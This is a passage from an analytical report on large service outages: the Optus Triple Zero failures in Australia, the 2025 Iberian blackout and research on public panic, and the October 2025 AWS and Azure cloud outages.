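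Michelle Rowland, the communications minister, went on the radio at about 7.40 to urge Optus to update its customers. Bayer Rosmarin phoned Rowland at 8.32 and gave a first interview at 10.40, more than six hours after the network failed. Later that morning she declined to explain the fault to the Australian Financial Review, saying that "there is no soundbite that is going to do it justice". The New South Wales government complained that its emergency management unit had heard nothing from Optus for four hours.

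The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry called the lack of information about the 2023 outage and its likely duration "the most frustrating aspect", and said some member businesses had still heard nothing from Optus two days later. Commentators had already criticised Optus for communicating badly in 2022, after attackers obtained the personal data of up to 9.8 million current and former customers. That breach gave customers good reason to fear another attack until 10.20 am, when Optus said it was confident that the outage was not a cyberattack.

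Bayer Rosmarin argued in her defence that the outage had made it harder for Optus to communicate, that there was little to report at first, and that customers could follow the news in the media. She also thought it would be unusual for a chief executive to appear in public during an outage. By the end of the day, Optus had issued nine media statements and she had given a dozen interviews. Her defence is partly reasonable, since Optus could not explain the fault before finding it, but the company could have admitted much earlier that the whole network was down, that it did not know why, and that emergency calls might fail.

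The eventual explanation started an argument about blame much like the one between CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Delta. An Optus spokesperson reportedly blamed Singtel's exchange. Singtel replied the next day that its upgrade was not the root cause. Bayer Rosmarin then told senators that the upgrade was only the "trigger" and the routers were the cause, while Cisco, which made the routers, said they had "performed as configured". These statements are technically compatible, but customers had heard all three companies deflect blame.

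### Resignation, inquiries and a penalty

Optus calculated that a refund for the lost day would come to only one or two Australian dollars per customer, and offered most mobile customers extra data instead. A consumer group called the offer a "hollow gesture", and the chamber of commerce pointed out that many customers already had unlimited plans. Bayer Rosmarin resigned on 20 November, three days after appearing before the Senate committee.

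The government commissioned a review from Richard Bean, a former deputy chair of ACMA, and accepted all 18 recommendations at the end of April 2024. Bean called for a standard specifying what companies must tell customers during an outage, for tests of the emergency system every six months, and for companies to share outage information with emergency services in real time. Bean also proposed a "custodian" to oversee Triple Zero from end to end. ABC News' *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information* (2024) reported Bean's finding that no single body had a complete view of the system.

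The Senate committee published its report that September. It judged Optus's communications "manifestly inadequate", according to *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability* (Davis, 2024). Its first recommendation was an enforceable standard for when and how companies must inform the government, emergency services and the public (Parliament of Australia, *Optus Network Outage*, 2024).

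ACMA completed its own investigation in November 2024, and Optus paid more than $12 million in penalties. According to ACMA's *Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024), the company left 2,145 people without access to the emergency service and failed to make 369 welfare checks. Nerida O'Loughlin, who chairs ACMA, said the outage "should have been preventable". The penalty was small for a company of this size, at about half of one per cent of the $2.36 billion in annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation that Optus later reported (iTnews, *Singtel open to selling "meaningful minority stake" in Optus*).

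### How an upgrade blocked emergency calls in 2025

The September 2025 outage began with a planned upgrade of 18 firewalls, which filter traffic between networks. Optus had hired Nokia to do the work, and the first 15 upgrades went well. Kerry Schott, who reviewed the outage for the Optus board, traced the failure of the sixteenth to decisions made over several weeks. TelSoc's *News and Events*, which reprints a trade newsletter's coverage of the review, describes those decisions in order.

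Engineers had not isolated this type of firewall in any of the six earlier upgrades, but an Optus engineer who was unsure of the procedure decided to do so "to err on the side of caution". That step is safe only if someone first diverts the traffic, and the instructions Optus sent to Nokia's operations centre in India did not clearly specify a diversion. On 17 September Nokia chose a written procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include one, although a newer procedure had been used at the same exchange weeks before. Three reviewers did not notice the omission. Nokia also classified the work as having "no impact", which allowed it to skip a deeper engineering review.

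| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after midnight, 18 September | Nokia locks a gateway that carries calls, and emergency calls routed through it start to fail |
| Minutes later | Nokia receives an alert and dismisses it as a result of the planned work |
| About half an hour later | After a second alert, Optus asks Nokia whether the work explains it, but nobody investigates |
| 10.13 am | The first of five customers tells Optus that they can't reach Triple Zero |
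| 1.31 pm | South Australia's ambulance service alerts Optus, which then tests emergency calls |
| 1.51 pm | Optus declares a major incident |
| 2.20 pm | Optus tells Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returns within minutes |
| 2.45 pm | Optus emails the federal communications department |
| 2.52 pm | Optus emails again to say that the fault is fixed and may have affected 10 calls |
| About 3.30 pm, 19 September | The department learns the full scale from ACMA |

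Ordinary calls dropped briefly and reconnected through other gateways, so most customers had no reason to suspect a problem. Optus measured emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure concentrated in South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory. Staff who checked the upgrade afterwards missed a rise in the rate of failed calls. Nokia had split the upgrade over two nights, which left the gateway locked for about 14 hours. Schott estimated that a single session would have taken about six hours.

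The five customers who phoned between 10.13 am and 2.11 pm all described the fault correctly. Call-centre staff were following a script about whether the caller was in immediate danger, and they passed on none of the reports. One customer asked for advice on buying a new handset, apparently thinking the phone was broken.

Optus's rival Telstra answers all Triple Zero calls before passing them to the police, fire or ambulance service, but it could not have raised the alarm from its own data. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reported that Telstra's monitoring had shown nothing unusual because the blocked calls never arrived. Telstra learned of the problem by text message at about 2.20 pm, when Optus was already fixing it.

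### What the authorities knew

The emails to the department, which Optus (2025) later supplied to a Senate inquiry, went to an outdated address, with copies to the minister's office. An official replied four days later, asking Optus to use the current address and noting that the department had already provided it. The wrong address probably mattered less than the contents of the emails, which described the fault as already fixed and as having affected perhaps 10 calls.

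Officials told senators in the Department of Infrastructure's *DITRDCSA Opening Statement* that the department did not learn of the full impact until about 3.30 pm the next day, and that it heard about it from ACMA before hearing from Optus. Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, learned of the scale of the failure and of the deaths only on the morning of 19 September, according to Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure*. Anika Wells, by then the communications minister, announced an ACMA investigation on 20 September.

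Optus raised its count of affected calls from 10 to 624, and then to 631 on 22 September after finding seven more callers whom nobody had yet checked on. Schott's final figure was 605 attempted calls, of which 455 never connected. Of the 150 that did, 84 went through Optus's own network by another route and only 66 went through a competitor's.

### Which deaths officials linked to the outage

Early reports linked four deaths to the failed calls. A government situation report of 24 September 2025, published in the Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-187*, listed an eight-week-old boy and a 68-year-old woman in South Australia, a 74-year-old man in Western Australia, and another person there who "may also have died as a result". By then South Australian police had said the outage was unlikely to have caused the baby's death. The department later told the Senate inquiry that the failure was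 linked to three deaths, and Optus eventually put the number at two.

A death linked to the outage was not necessarily caused by it. Hundreds of people failed to reach an operator, and some people died in households or situations where someone had tried to call. Whether an ambulance would have saved any of them is a question for the coroners. The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reported that their investigations were still under way in September 2026.

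### The Schott review and its critics

In her December 2025 report, Schott counted at least ten mistakes, which she said "can only be explained by a lack of care" and of discipline in following procedure. She thought the real tragedy was how long the outage lasted, given the warnings. She also criticised management. Optus's own auditors had already identified many of the problems but lacked the standing to get their recommendations acted on, and one crisis manual, at more than 40 pages, was too long for anyone to read in a crisis.

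The board accepted all 21 recommendations. It kept Rue as chief executive, but Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reported that it promised financial penalties and some dismissals for staff it considered accountable. In 2023, by contrast, the chief executive had left after an outcry that was largely about communication.

*Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, criticized the review for this emphasis on individuals. It argued that the engineers had followed the approved procedure exactly, so calling them careless left important questions unanswered, such as why Nokia chose the 2022 procedure and why three reviewers missed the gap. The review does leave those questions open, and it is hard to stop other engineers from making the same choice without knowing why a sensible one made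 it. But the post goes too far in claiming that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow process. Engineers skipped planning meetings, and Nokia misclassified the risk of the work, so it bypassed the people whose job was to question it.

### What Australia had learned by September 2025

Optus fixed the fault behind the 2023 outage soon afterwards by reconfiguring its routers, but the 2025 outage had a different cause. The new standard on telling customers about outages had also taken effect by then, on 31 December 2024 for major outages and on 30 June 2025 for significant local ones. It helped little on 18 September 2025 because Optus couldn't announce an outage it hadn't noticed. A duty on AI providers to report their failures would have the same limit.

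The rule requiring companies to wilt, or switch off, their towers took effect only on 1 November 2025, about a year and a half after the government accepted Bean's recommendations and six weeks after the second outage. Having the rule earlier might not have made a difference. Officials noted in the situation report that it covered failures of the core network, whereas in September everything except emergency calls appeared to be working. Switching off the towers would also have cut off every Optus customer in the affected states.

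Other lessons from 2023 were general enough to have helped in 2025, but Optus had not learned them. After the first outage it hired the accounting firm EY to review its welfare checks, and EY found that Optus had no formal plan for training staff to do them. Optus introduced training, yet in 2025 it again gave the authorities a count of failed emergency calls that was far too low. It began monitoring emergency calls around the clock only after the second outage. By May 2026 it had also added more automated test calls and given call-centre staff a way to contact the monitoring team directly. Regular test calls in each state would probably have revealed the blocked gateway long before the ambulance service did.

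### Whether Optus alone was to blame

Greens Senator Sarah Hanson-Young, who chaired the second Senate inquiry, said in the party's *Optus failures show telco must have its license reviewed* (2025) that "Optus failed at every step". The length of the outage supports this view, because Optus and Nokia received alerts within the first hour and accurate complaints from the public by mid-morning. If they had acted on the first alert, most of the 455 calls would probably have gone through.

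The argument for sharing the blame is based on how phones handled emergency calls. An ordinary call could reconnect through another gateway, but each emergency call had to register afresh, and whether it then tried another gateway, another company or an older technology depended on the phone. In laboratory tests, models behaved differently. If an Apple phone got no response for 10 to 12 seconds, it started searching for a 3G network, though Australia had shut its 3G networks down. Some phones eventually reached another company after 40 to 60 seconds, a long time for someone in an emergency to stay on the line, and others never did.

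A setting on Optus's network appears to have made this worse. Optus gave an emergency call 10 seconds to connect before the phone had to try something else, while its competitors allowed 150 to 600 seconds. It had shortened the time from 600 seconds after regulators raised concerns about one Google handset, the Pixel 6A, which could not retry failed emergency calls. The regulators' concern was legitimate but does not excuse Optus, because Google's software update had resolved the problem and the other companies still used much longer settings. Optus has since returned to 600 seconds.

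Handset makers and regulators therefore share responsibility for the backup, which failed for different reasons in the two outages. Schott called phones' failure to "camp on" to other networks "most troubling" and possibly a matter for the whole industry. But Optus and its contractor caused the fault and let it continue for 14 hours, so they bear most of the blame for the harm.

Hanson-Young called the regulator, ACMA, "more of a lap dog than a watchdog", and the inquiry's final report in September 2026 criticised its slow investigations and weak powers to gather information. Telstra has had failures too. ACMA fined it about $3 million over a 90-minute disruption at its emergency call centre, and its national outage in July 2026 affected more than 600 emergency calls, according to Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage*. Such frequent faults at more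 than one company suggest that the rules and their enforcement were inadequate.

### Court action and the proposals of 2026

ACMA took Optus to the Federal Court in July 2026, alleging 1,005 breaches of its duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it (ACMA, 2026). The maximum penalty is $250,000 for each breach, a theoretical total of about $251 million. O'Loughlin said one reason for going to court was that another major outage had happened so soon after 2023, which fits Coombs's view that people blame an organisation more when it has had similar crises before.

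The Senate inquiry examined eight failures between 2018 and July 2026 and made 11 recommendations. Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands* (2026) described the most ambitious, which was to create a public body to take over answering emergency calls from Telstra. The committee also recommended automatic compensation for customers and mandatory roaming, which would let people use a competitor's network whenever their own was unavailable. Labor senators opposed mandatory roaming, and senators from the opposition Coalition wanted to wait for a separate inquiry by the competition regulator.

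That same month, a hardware failure at an exchange caused another Optus outage, which blocked 46 emergency calls (Information Age, *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls*, 2026). Police carried out welfare checks, and Optus said that this time it had responded "immediately".

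## The Iberian blackout of April 2025 and the question of disorder

When the electricity failed in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, nearly every automated service stopped with it, whereas the Optus fault that September was so narrow that most Australians noticed nothing. Many officials assume that people who lose so many services at once will panic or start looting. The Iberian blackout is a good test of that assumption because tens of millions of people lost the same services in the same minute, and pollsters and epidemiologists soon studied what happened.

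### Ten hours without power

At 12:33 on Monday 28 April 2025, the voltage in southern Spain rose above what grid equipment can tolerate. Power stations disconnected to prevent damage, which pushed the voltage higher and made more of them disconnect. Within about half a minute, the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal had collapsed. Parts of northern Spain and Andalusia had power again by about 5 pm, but most of the peninsula went without for around ten hours. The Portuguese grid was fully running soon after midnight and the Spanish one by about 4 am.

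Trains stopped where they were, and rescuers helped some 35,000 stranded passengers. Traffic lights went dark. Shops could not take cards, and many closed. Mobile networks ran for a while on batteries at their masts, then became congested or failed, and internet traffic fell to 17 per cent of normal. Hospitals mostly kept working on generators.

### What people did

In Galicia, in north-western Spain, the National Police recorded five offences on the day of the blackout, compared with 13 the day before. The Guardia Civil, which polices rural areas, recorded none that night and four the night before, according to the local news site Vigoé. The numbers are small, and some victims may have been unable to report crimes while the phones were down. The province of Pontevedra also had 91 patrols out overnight, which its government representative called unprecedented, so the figures can't show how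 people would have behaved without the police. There is little sign of trouble elsewhere either. Alicante Today's *Spain blackout* described stories of looting after dark as "minimal".

The emergency services were busy for reasons other than disorder. Galicia's emergency line took almost 2,500 calls and handled more than 700 incidents, nearly double the number on the same day in 2024. At first most callers were stuck in lifts. In the afternoon, many were people with limited mobility who could not manage without a lift, and about thirty had questions about oxygen machines or problems with them. The line failed for a time, and volunteer radio amateurs helped the authorities to communicate.

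People also queued for cash, water, tinned food, batteries and radios. Some retailers told Alicante Today that their queues were longer than during the panic buying of the Covid-19 pandemic. "Panic" is a poor word for this, because buying water and finding banknotes was sensible for each household, even if it emptied the shelves for others. Nobody knew when the power would return, and the shops that stayed open often took only cash.

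CIS's *Encuesta flash sobre el apagón eléctrico del 28 de abril* (2025), a survey by Spain's state polling institute, covered 1,752 adults in the days after the blackout. About 22 per cent said they had felt afraid at some point, and women were about twice as likely as men to say so. When asked how their neighbours and the other people they saw had behaved, 88 per cent said well or very well and fewer than 4 per cent said badly. Only 3 per cent had bought or borrowed a battery radio that day, though half already had one. Respondents already knew the episode had ended well, which may have softened their memories, but they are unlikely to have missed a large riot.

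### Deaths after the blackout

Officials linked eight deaths to the blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four people died from fire or fumes, including three members of one family who had apparently been running a faulty generator at home. The Portuguese victim was a 77-year-old woman who depended on a ventilator at home, and RTP Madeira reported that the health ministry had ordered an audit of the circumstances.

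The full death toll may be much higher. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died if the power had stayed on, allowing for temperature, season, public holidays and the pandemic. Over the day of the blackout and the two days after it, Spain had about 167 more deaths than predicted, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 28 to 300. Almost none of the excess fell on the day itself, and women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of the excess deaths. They found no clear increase in Portugal.

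Spain's own monitoring system gave a similar estimate but weaker evidence. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 extra deaths over the same three days, with a range that included zero. Of the 162 days they compared, from six different years, eleven began a three-day period with a larger excess, so ordinary fluctuation could explain the figure. Konstantinoudis and Riou also found no clear excess over the full week, perhaps because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. If the blackout did kill more than eight people, the victims' ages suggest that they died because their care failed, at home or in nursing homes, rather than because of disorder in the streets.

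### Cyberattacks and "atmospheric vibration"

Many people immediately suspected an attack, as Americans would during the outages of November 2026. Juan Manuel Moreno, the president of Andalusia, suggested that a cyberattack was the likely cause. In Portugal, people forwarded a fabricated news item in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, blamed Russia.

Another false explanation sounded more scientific. News organisations around the world quoted a statement, apparently from the Portuguese grid operator REN, that extreme temperature changes in Spain had caused a rare phenomenon called "induced atmospheric vibration" in high-voltage lines. REN denied issuing the statement, but the phrase had already spread widely, partly because a grid operator could be expected to know the cause.

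Failing phones made such stories harder to correct. People could forward a message while the masts still had battery power and then lose their connection before a denial arrived. Many then relied on the radio. In the CIS survey, 62 per cent of respondents had listened to it during the blackout, but more than a third of them took over two hours to tune in. Nearly 90 per cent of listeners rated their station's information as good or very good.

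The government did worse, with 60 per cent of respondents calling its information insufficient. Most of them wanted to know more about the cause or when the power would return, though 24 per cent complained mainly that officials had been too slow to appear. Critics have often accused CIS of favouring the government, which makes this unflattering result easier to believe.

On 29 April, Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's high-voltage grid, ruled out a cyberattack on its systems. The same day the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said he would not rule out any hypothesis until government specialists had checked the computer records of Red Eléctrica and the power companies. La Moncloa's *Comparecencia del presidente del Gobierno* (2025), the official transcript, also records him asking people not to spread rumours and saying there was no conclusive proof of terrorism or of an experiment gone wrong.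 Waiting for the records was reasonable, but it meant the public heard the grid operator dismiss an attack while the prime minister kept the possibility open. In the CIS survey, 46 per cent attributed the blackout to an accident or technical failure and 27 per cent to a deliberate act such as a cyberattack. Among people aged 18 to 24, 40 per cent believed it was deliberate. The government reported in June that it had found no evidence of an attack.

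### Who failed to control the voltage

Sánchez urged patience about the cause, but on 29 April he promised to hold "all private operators" to account, adding only later in the same appearance that this applied if they turned out to be responsible. He said that people who linked the blackout to a lack of nuclear power were either lying or ignorant. He also described Redeia, the parent company of Red Eléctrica, as a private operator, but El Cronista's *Corte de luz masivo en España* pointed out that the state owns 20 per cent of Redeia, which the government was investigating.

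The Spanish government's report of 17 June 2025 found that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled too few conventional power stations to keep the voltage steady. Red Eléctrica replied the next day that it had scheduled enough, and that there would have been no blackout if those stations had kept it steady as required. The power companies have blamed Red Eléctrica ever since. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the head of their association said that on the day of the blackout the operator was using less synchronous generation than at any other time that year, despite repeated warnings about voltage. Synchronous generation comes from plants with large spinning turbines, such as gas, nuclear and hydroelectric stations, which help to stabilise the grid.

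The opposition made the blackout an argument about energy policy. In a speech published by the conservative Partido Popular (2026), its leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, accused the government of hiding behind complexity and said the ultimate cause was an imbalance between solar power and synchronous sources.

The official European investigation did not fully support any of these accounts. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member panel chaired by experts from two unaffected operators. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations on the grid, gaps in voltage control, and generators that reduced their output or disconnected too quickly. The blackout was the first in Europe caused by excess voltage. ECO News headlined its coverage *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026).

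The findings weaken the simplest argument against renewable energy. The chair of ENTSO-E's board said the problem was voltage control, regardless of the type of generation. But many renewable plants were running on a fixed setting and did not respond when the voltage changed, so the way Spain had connected them to the grid mattered. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports that Red Eléctrica, which had taken part in the investigation, denied wrongdoing after the findings were published.

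Legal responsibility is a matter for Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC. In June 2026, Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) put the possible fines at €558 million. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reported in December that the first fines would be far smaller, because they concern minor infringements with a maximum of €600,000. Three cases are in the most serious category, including those against Redeia and the power company Iberdrola, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026). It has also warned that nobody has ever fully tested the procedure for restarting the grid,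 according to González's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (2026).

### Quarantelli's case against mass panic

The calm in Spain is consistent with the account of panic given by Enrico Quarantelli, an American sociologist who studied disasters for half a century. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), he described panic as a fearful flight in which people lose self-control and stop considering others. He thought it required an unusual combination of beliefs: that they may soon be trapped, that they can do nothing about the danger, and that nobody will help them. People who see no way out have nowhere to run, and those with family or colleagues nearby usually stay with them.

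Quarantelli later helped found the Disaster Research Center, whose researchers interviewed survivors of floods, fires, explosions and earthquakes. They found plenty of fear but very little panic. People looked for relatives, kept doing their jobs and helped strangers, often before any rescuers arrived. Even deadly crushes can have causes other than panic. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied the crush that killed 11 people before a 1979 concert by The Who in Cincinnati. He found that many in the crowd had tried to help one another, and that people further back did not know anyone had fallen.

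Quarantelli defines panic so narrowly that it is rare almost by definition. The definition excludes hoarding and frightened crowds that leave in good order. But the narrow sense is the one that matters to an official who worries that a warning will cause a stampede.

Conditions in Madrid's metro could have led to such a stampede. When the power failed, about 150,000 passengers were in the system, and 44 trains had stopped in tunnels. Periódico Avenida reported that everyone got out safely and that nobody needed medical help. This supports Quarantelli, although it was not the hardest test. The passengers had company and could see no fire or smoke, so few of them had reason to think they were in danger.

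### Elite panic

In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess observed that people almost always attribute panic to the public, although officials can panic too and can do more harm when they do. They distinguished officials who fear that the public will panic, those who cause panic, and those who panic themselves. Officials who fear the public may withhold a warning or treat people who need help as a threat. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for example, the mayor of New Orleans ordered police officers to stop rescuing people and deal with looters, in response to reports of violence that turned out to be greatly exaggerated.

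The Spanish case only weakly supports this idea. The interior minister declared an emergency of national interest in several regions, in an order published in the official gazette (BOE, 2025), and the authorities deployed large numbers of police. But officials did not portray the public as dangerous. Sánchez praised people's civic behaviour, and the government's representative in Pontevedra called it "exemplary", according to Vigoé.

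Sánchez was slow to address the public, first speaking about five and a half hours after the power failed. Calling this elite panic would require evidence that officials withheld information because they feared the reaction. People most wanted to know the cause, and the government did not know it. At about 4 pm, Red Eléctrica told the public that restoring power would take an estimated six to ten hours, a forecast that a government afraid of its citizens might have suppressed. *When the lights went out*, an article on Portugal's health service, includes a timeline showing that the Portuguese authorities activated a crisis communication plan 32 minutes into the blackout.

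### New York in 1977 and 2003

The best-known counterexample to this calm is New York in July 1977, when thousands of people looted shops during a blackout set off by lightning strikes. The city had very little looting when it lost power again in August 2003, in a failure that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

| | 1977 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Power failed | About 9:35 pm, 13 July | About 4:10 pm, 14 August |
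| Time to full restoration | About 25 hours | About 29 hours |
| Damage | 1,616 shops looted or damaged; 1,037 fires | Scattered looting |
| Arrests | About 3,800 | About 850, compared with 950 on a usual day |
| Murders in the city that year | More than 1,500 | Just under 600 |

The hour at which the power failed explains the difference better than darkness or heat, since both blackouts lasted through the night and came in hot weather. On 14 August 2003 shopkeepers were still at work and had about four hours of daylight to lower their shutters or arrange for someone to stand guard, whereas in 1977 most had gone home before the power failed.

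Others point to the state of the city. New York in 1977 had recently come close to bankruptcy and laid off thousands of police officers, and unemployment was very high in the neighbourhoods where most of the looting took place. By 2003 crime had fallen steeply and the police force was much larger. Some commentators also credited a sense of solidarity left by the attacks of 11 September 2001. That is harder to test, and New Yorkers had also behaved well in the blackout of November 1965, without any such attack. The 1965 blackout began in the early evening and came before the city's financial crisis, so it fits the timing and economic explanations equally well, and three blackouts in one city are too few to separate them.

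Looting also differs from panic. *Blackout Looting!* (1979), by Robert Curvin and Bruce Porter, describes waves of looters, with experienced criminals starting within minutes, followed by groups of young people and later by otherwise law-abiding residents. The looters went to shops for goods they wanted, whereas Quarantelli used "panic" to mean blind flight. The 1977 looting therefore does not refute the claim that mass panic is rare, but it does refute any broader claim that people always cooperate in a crisis.

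Quarantelli accepted that exceptions exist. After studying the looting that followed Hurricane Hugo on the Caribbean island of St Croix in 1989, he suggested that mass looting needs severe inequality, an existing tolerance of petty theft and an ineffective police force. New York in 1977 fits these conditions reasonably well, unlike Spain in 2025. But Quarantelli derived them from places where looting had already happened, and many poor, badly policed cities have had disasters without mass looting.

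Elite panic explains little of the contrast. In 1977 the disorder was real, and Mayor Abraham Beame chose not to call in the National Guard. In 2003 Mayor Michael Bloomberg told people on the afternoon of the blackout that there was no sign of terrorism. This may have helped, but early reassurance would probably not have stopped people who were already breaking into shops in 1977.

The 2003 blackout was orderly but still deadly. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite an earlier estimate that accidental deaths rose by 122 per cent during the blackout and other deaths by 25 per cent. The largest increase was among people aged 65 to 74. As in Spain, crime figures would not have shown these deaths.

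### From power cuts to software outages

A power cut is usually a harsher shock than the loss of software, since it also stops lights, lifts and refrigerators. If most people stayed calm through the blackout, they are unlikely to riot when an app or a payment system fails for a day. A longer failure could be different, because Spaniards went only ten hours without power, in mild spring weather, with cash and food at home and some food still on sale, and the power was coming back before the night was over.

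A power cut is also easier to understand than a software failure. Anyone in the street can see that the traffic lights are off and that the neighbours have the same problem, and one battery radio can inform a whole building. When a software service fails, people may be alone at their screens, unsure whether anyone else is affected. Some will suspect their own equipment, like the Optus customer who asked about buying a new handset. With phones and the internet still working, rumours can spread further than they did in Spain, but so can corrections. Users may also be able to switch to a rival service, which nobody could do with the grid, so the Iberian blackout can't show how a rival would cope with a sudden rush of new users.

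The CIS survey gives some idea of which services people miss most. Respondents could name two, and 62 per cent mentioned electricity at home, 56 per cent telephones, 26 per cent the internet and only 10 per cent card payments. Most people can put off a purchase for ten hours more easily than a call to check that their family is safe. The order might well be different after a week without card payments.

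## The cloud failures of late 2025 and the alarm over concentration

Three failures within a month showed how often services such as banking apps depend on one of a handful of firms. The public is far less aware of this dependence than people in Spain were of their reliance on the power grid. Amazon Web Services (AWS) broke down on 20 October 2025, Microsoft's Azure on 29 October and Cloudflare on 18 November. None was an attack and none lasted a full day, but together they made concentration risk a concern for parliaments and regulators as well as specialists.

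### Renting computers from a few companies

A business that runs a website or an app can buy its own computers or rent computing power, storage and databases from a cloud company, which owns the data centres and charges for use. In CyberScoop's *With each cloud outage, calls for government action grow louder*, the computer scientist Benjamin Lee said that renting is much more efficient but has also created "to some extent, a single point of failure". AWS has about 30 per cent of the world market and Azure about 20 per cent. In Britain, the three largest providers supply 73 per cent of cloud services, according to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee.

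Cloud companies group their data centres into regions and divide each region into zones, so that a fire or power cut in one zone should not stop the others. Customers choose a region, but many depend on AWS's oldest and largest one, in Northern Virginia, without choosing it. One reason, according to James Davenport of the University of Bath in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Amazon internet services outage*, is that AWS opened its first British region only in December 2016, ten years after AWS launched. A British firm that signed up earlier would have to go through its whole system to move every part, and nobody would notice a missed part because it would keep working.

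Virginia also houses the control plane for most of AWS, meaning the systems that create, change and remove the computing resources customers rent. An analyst quoted in Computing's *AWS outage exposes critical cloud vulnerabilities and raises sovereignty concerns* said that only the US government's regions and a separate European cloud operate without it. Firms can also depend on Virginia through a supplier whose software runs there.

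Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors. It keeps copies of pages close to visitors and filters out attacks, and about a fifth of the world's websites use it. Azure Front Door, the part of Azure that failed, does a similar job for Microsoft and its customers.

### How AWS lost an address

The fault on 20 October was in the domain name system (DNS), which turns the name of an online service into the numerical address of a computer. The DNS entry for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use, was missing.

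AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the disruption to a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations finish in an unlucky order. One program regularly produced plans listing the addresses for DynamoDB, and three copies of a second program, each in a separate zone, applied them. Each copy checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the current one.

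That morning one copy was unusually slow. While it worked, a second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then replaced the new plan with its old one in DynamoDB's main entry, because its check was out of date. The second copy's cleanup deleted that old plan, although it was now in use. This left the entry empty and in a state that the automation could not repair.

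The three copies were supposed to back one another up, but they all followed the same flawed rules. BTW Media points out that a fourth copy might not have helped.

### From three hours to fourteen

Engineers found the source within an hour and restored the entry in less than three. Most of the outage came afterwards, as other AWS services failed to recover.

| What failed | UK time, 20 October | Why |
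|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 7.48 am to 10.40 am | Its address was missing |
| Customers' access to AWS's support desk | 7.48 am to 10.40 am | A system that checks accounts gave wrong answers |
| Starting new virtual servers | 7.48 am to 9.50 pm | AWS lost track of which machines were available, then had a backlog |
| Some load balancers, which share traffic among servers | 1.30 pm to 10.09 pm | Health checks wrongly removed working equipment |

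AWS rents out virtual servers that run on its physical machines. A management system contacts each machine every few minutes to renew a "lease", and needs DynamoDB to do so. During the three hours without DynamoDB, leases expired across the region. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew them all, but the renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

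New servers then started without their network settings, which were stuck in another backlog. Automatic health checks marked these servers as faulty and took them out of service, sometimes along with working equipment, until engineers turned off part of this safeguard.

Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, so the effects on customers were uneven. According to BTW Media, the software company Buildkite coped well at first but had problems hours later, when traffic rose during the American working day and the company could not add servers.

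### Who was affected

Gerace (2025), in *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial firms after Amazon server outage*, reported that the outage disrupted more than 1,000 companies. Those affected included the banks Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, the games Roblox and Fortnite, and the messaging services Snapchat, Signal and Slack. Ring doorbells and Alexa voice assistants stopped responding properly. Callers to businesses that used Amazon's call-centre software heard engaged tones or silence.

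In Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025), a British minister confirms that the outage affected the Home Office, the driver licensing agency, the benefits department and the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC). In the United States, the government's environmental satellite and data service delivered almost all its products late, and the patent office directed applicants to other ways of filing.

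The outage also made it harder to share information about it. AWS's support desk had moved to another region, as designed, but the faulty account checks locked out legitimate customers. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge professor of communications systems, said that engineers normally trade information about outages on Signal or Slack, and both were down. The software company Postman hosted its status page on AWS, which delayed its announcements.

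### A faulty setting at Microsoft

Azure's failure began at 15.41 UTC on 29 October and lasted more than eight hours. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains that two versions of Microsoft's software handled a series of changes to customers' settings, which produced data that the company's servers could not process safely.

Microsoft sent the data out in stages and checked the servers' health at each one, a precaution CrowdStrike had not taken with its faulty file in 2024. Every check passed because the crash happened later, during a clean-up step. By then the faulty data had also replaced the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for emergencies. Reloading the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers took about four and a half hours.

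Microsoft first attributed the outage to "an inadvertent tenant configuration change". Because "tenant" is the industry's word for a customer, readers could have thought a customer had made a mistake. As Microsoft learned more, it said that the customers' changes were valid and that the fault was in its own systems, according to an explanation one customer passed on in Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption*.

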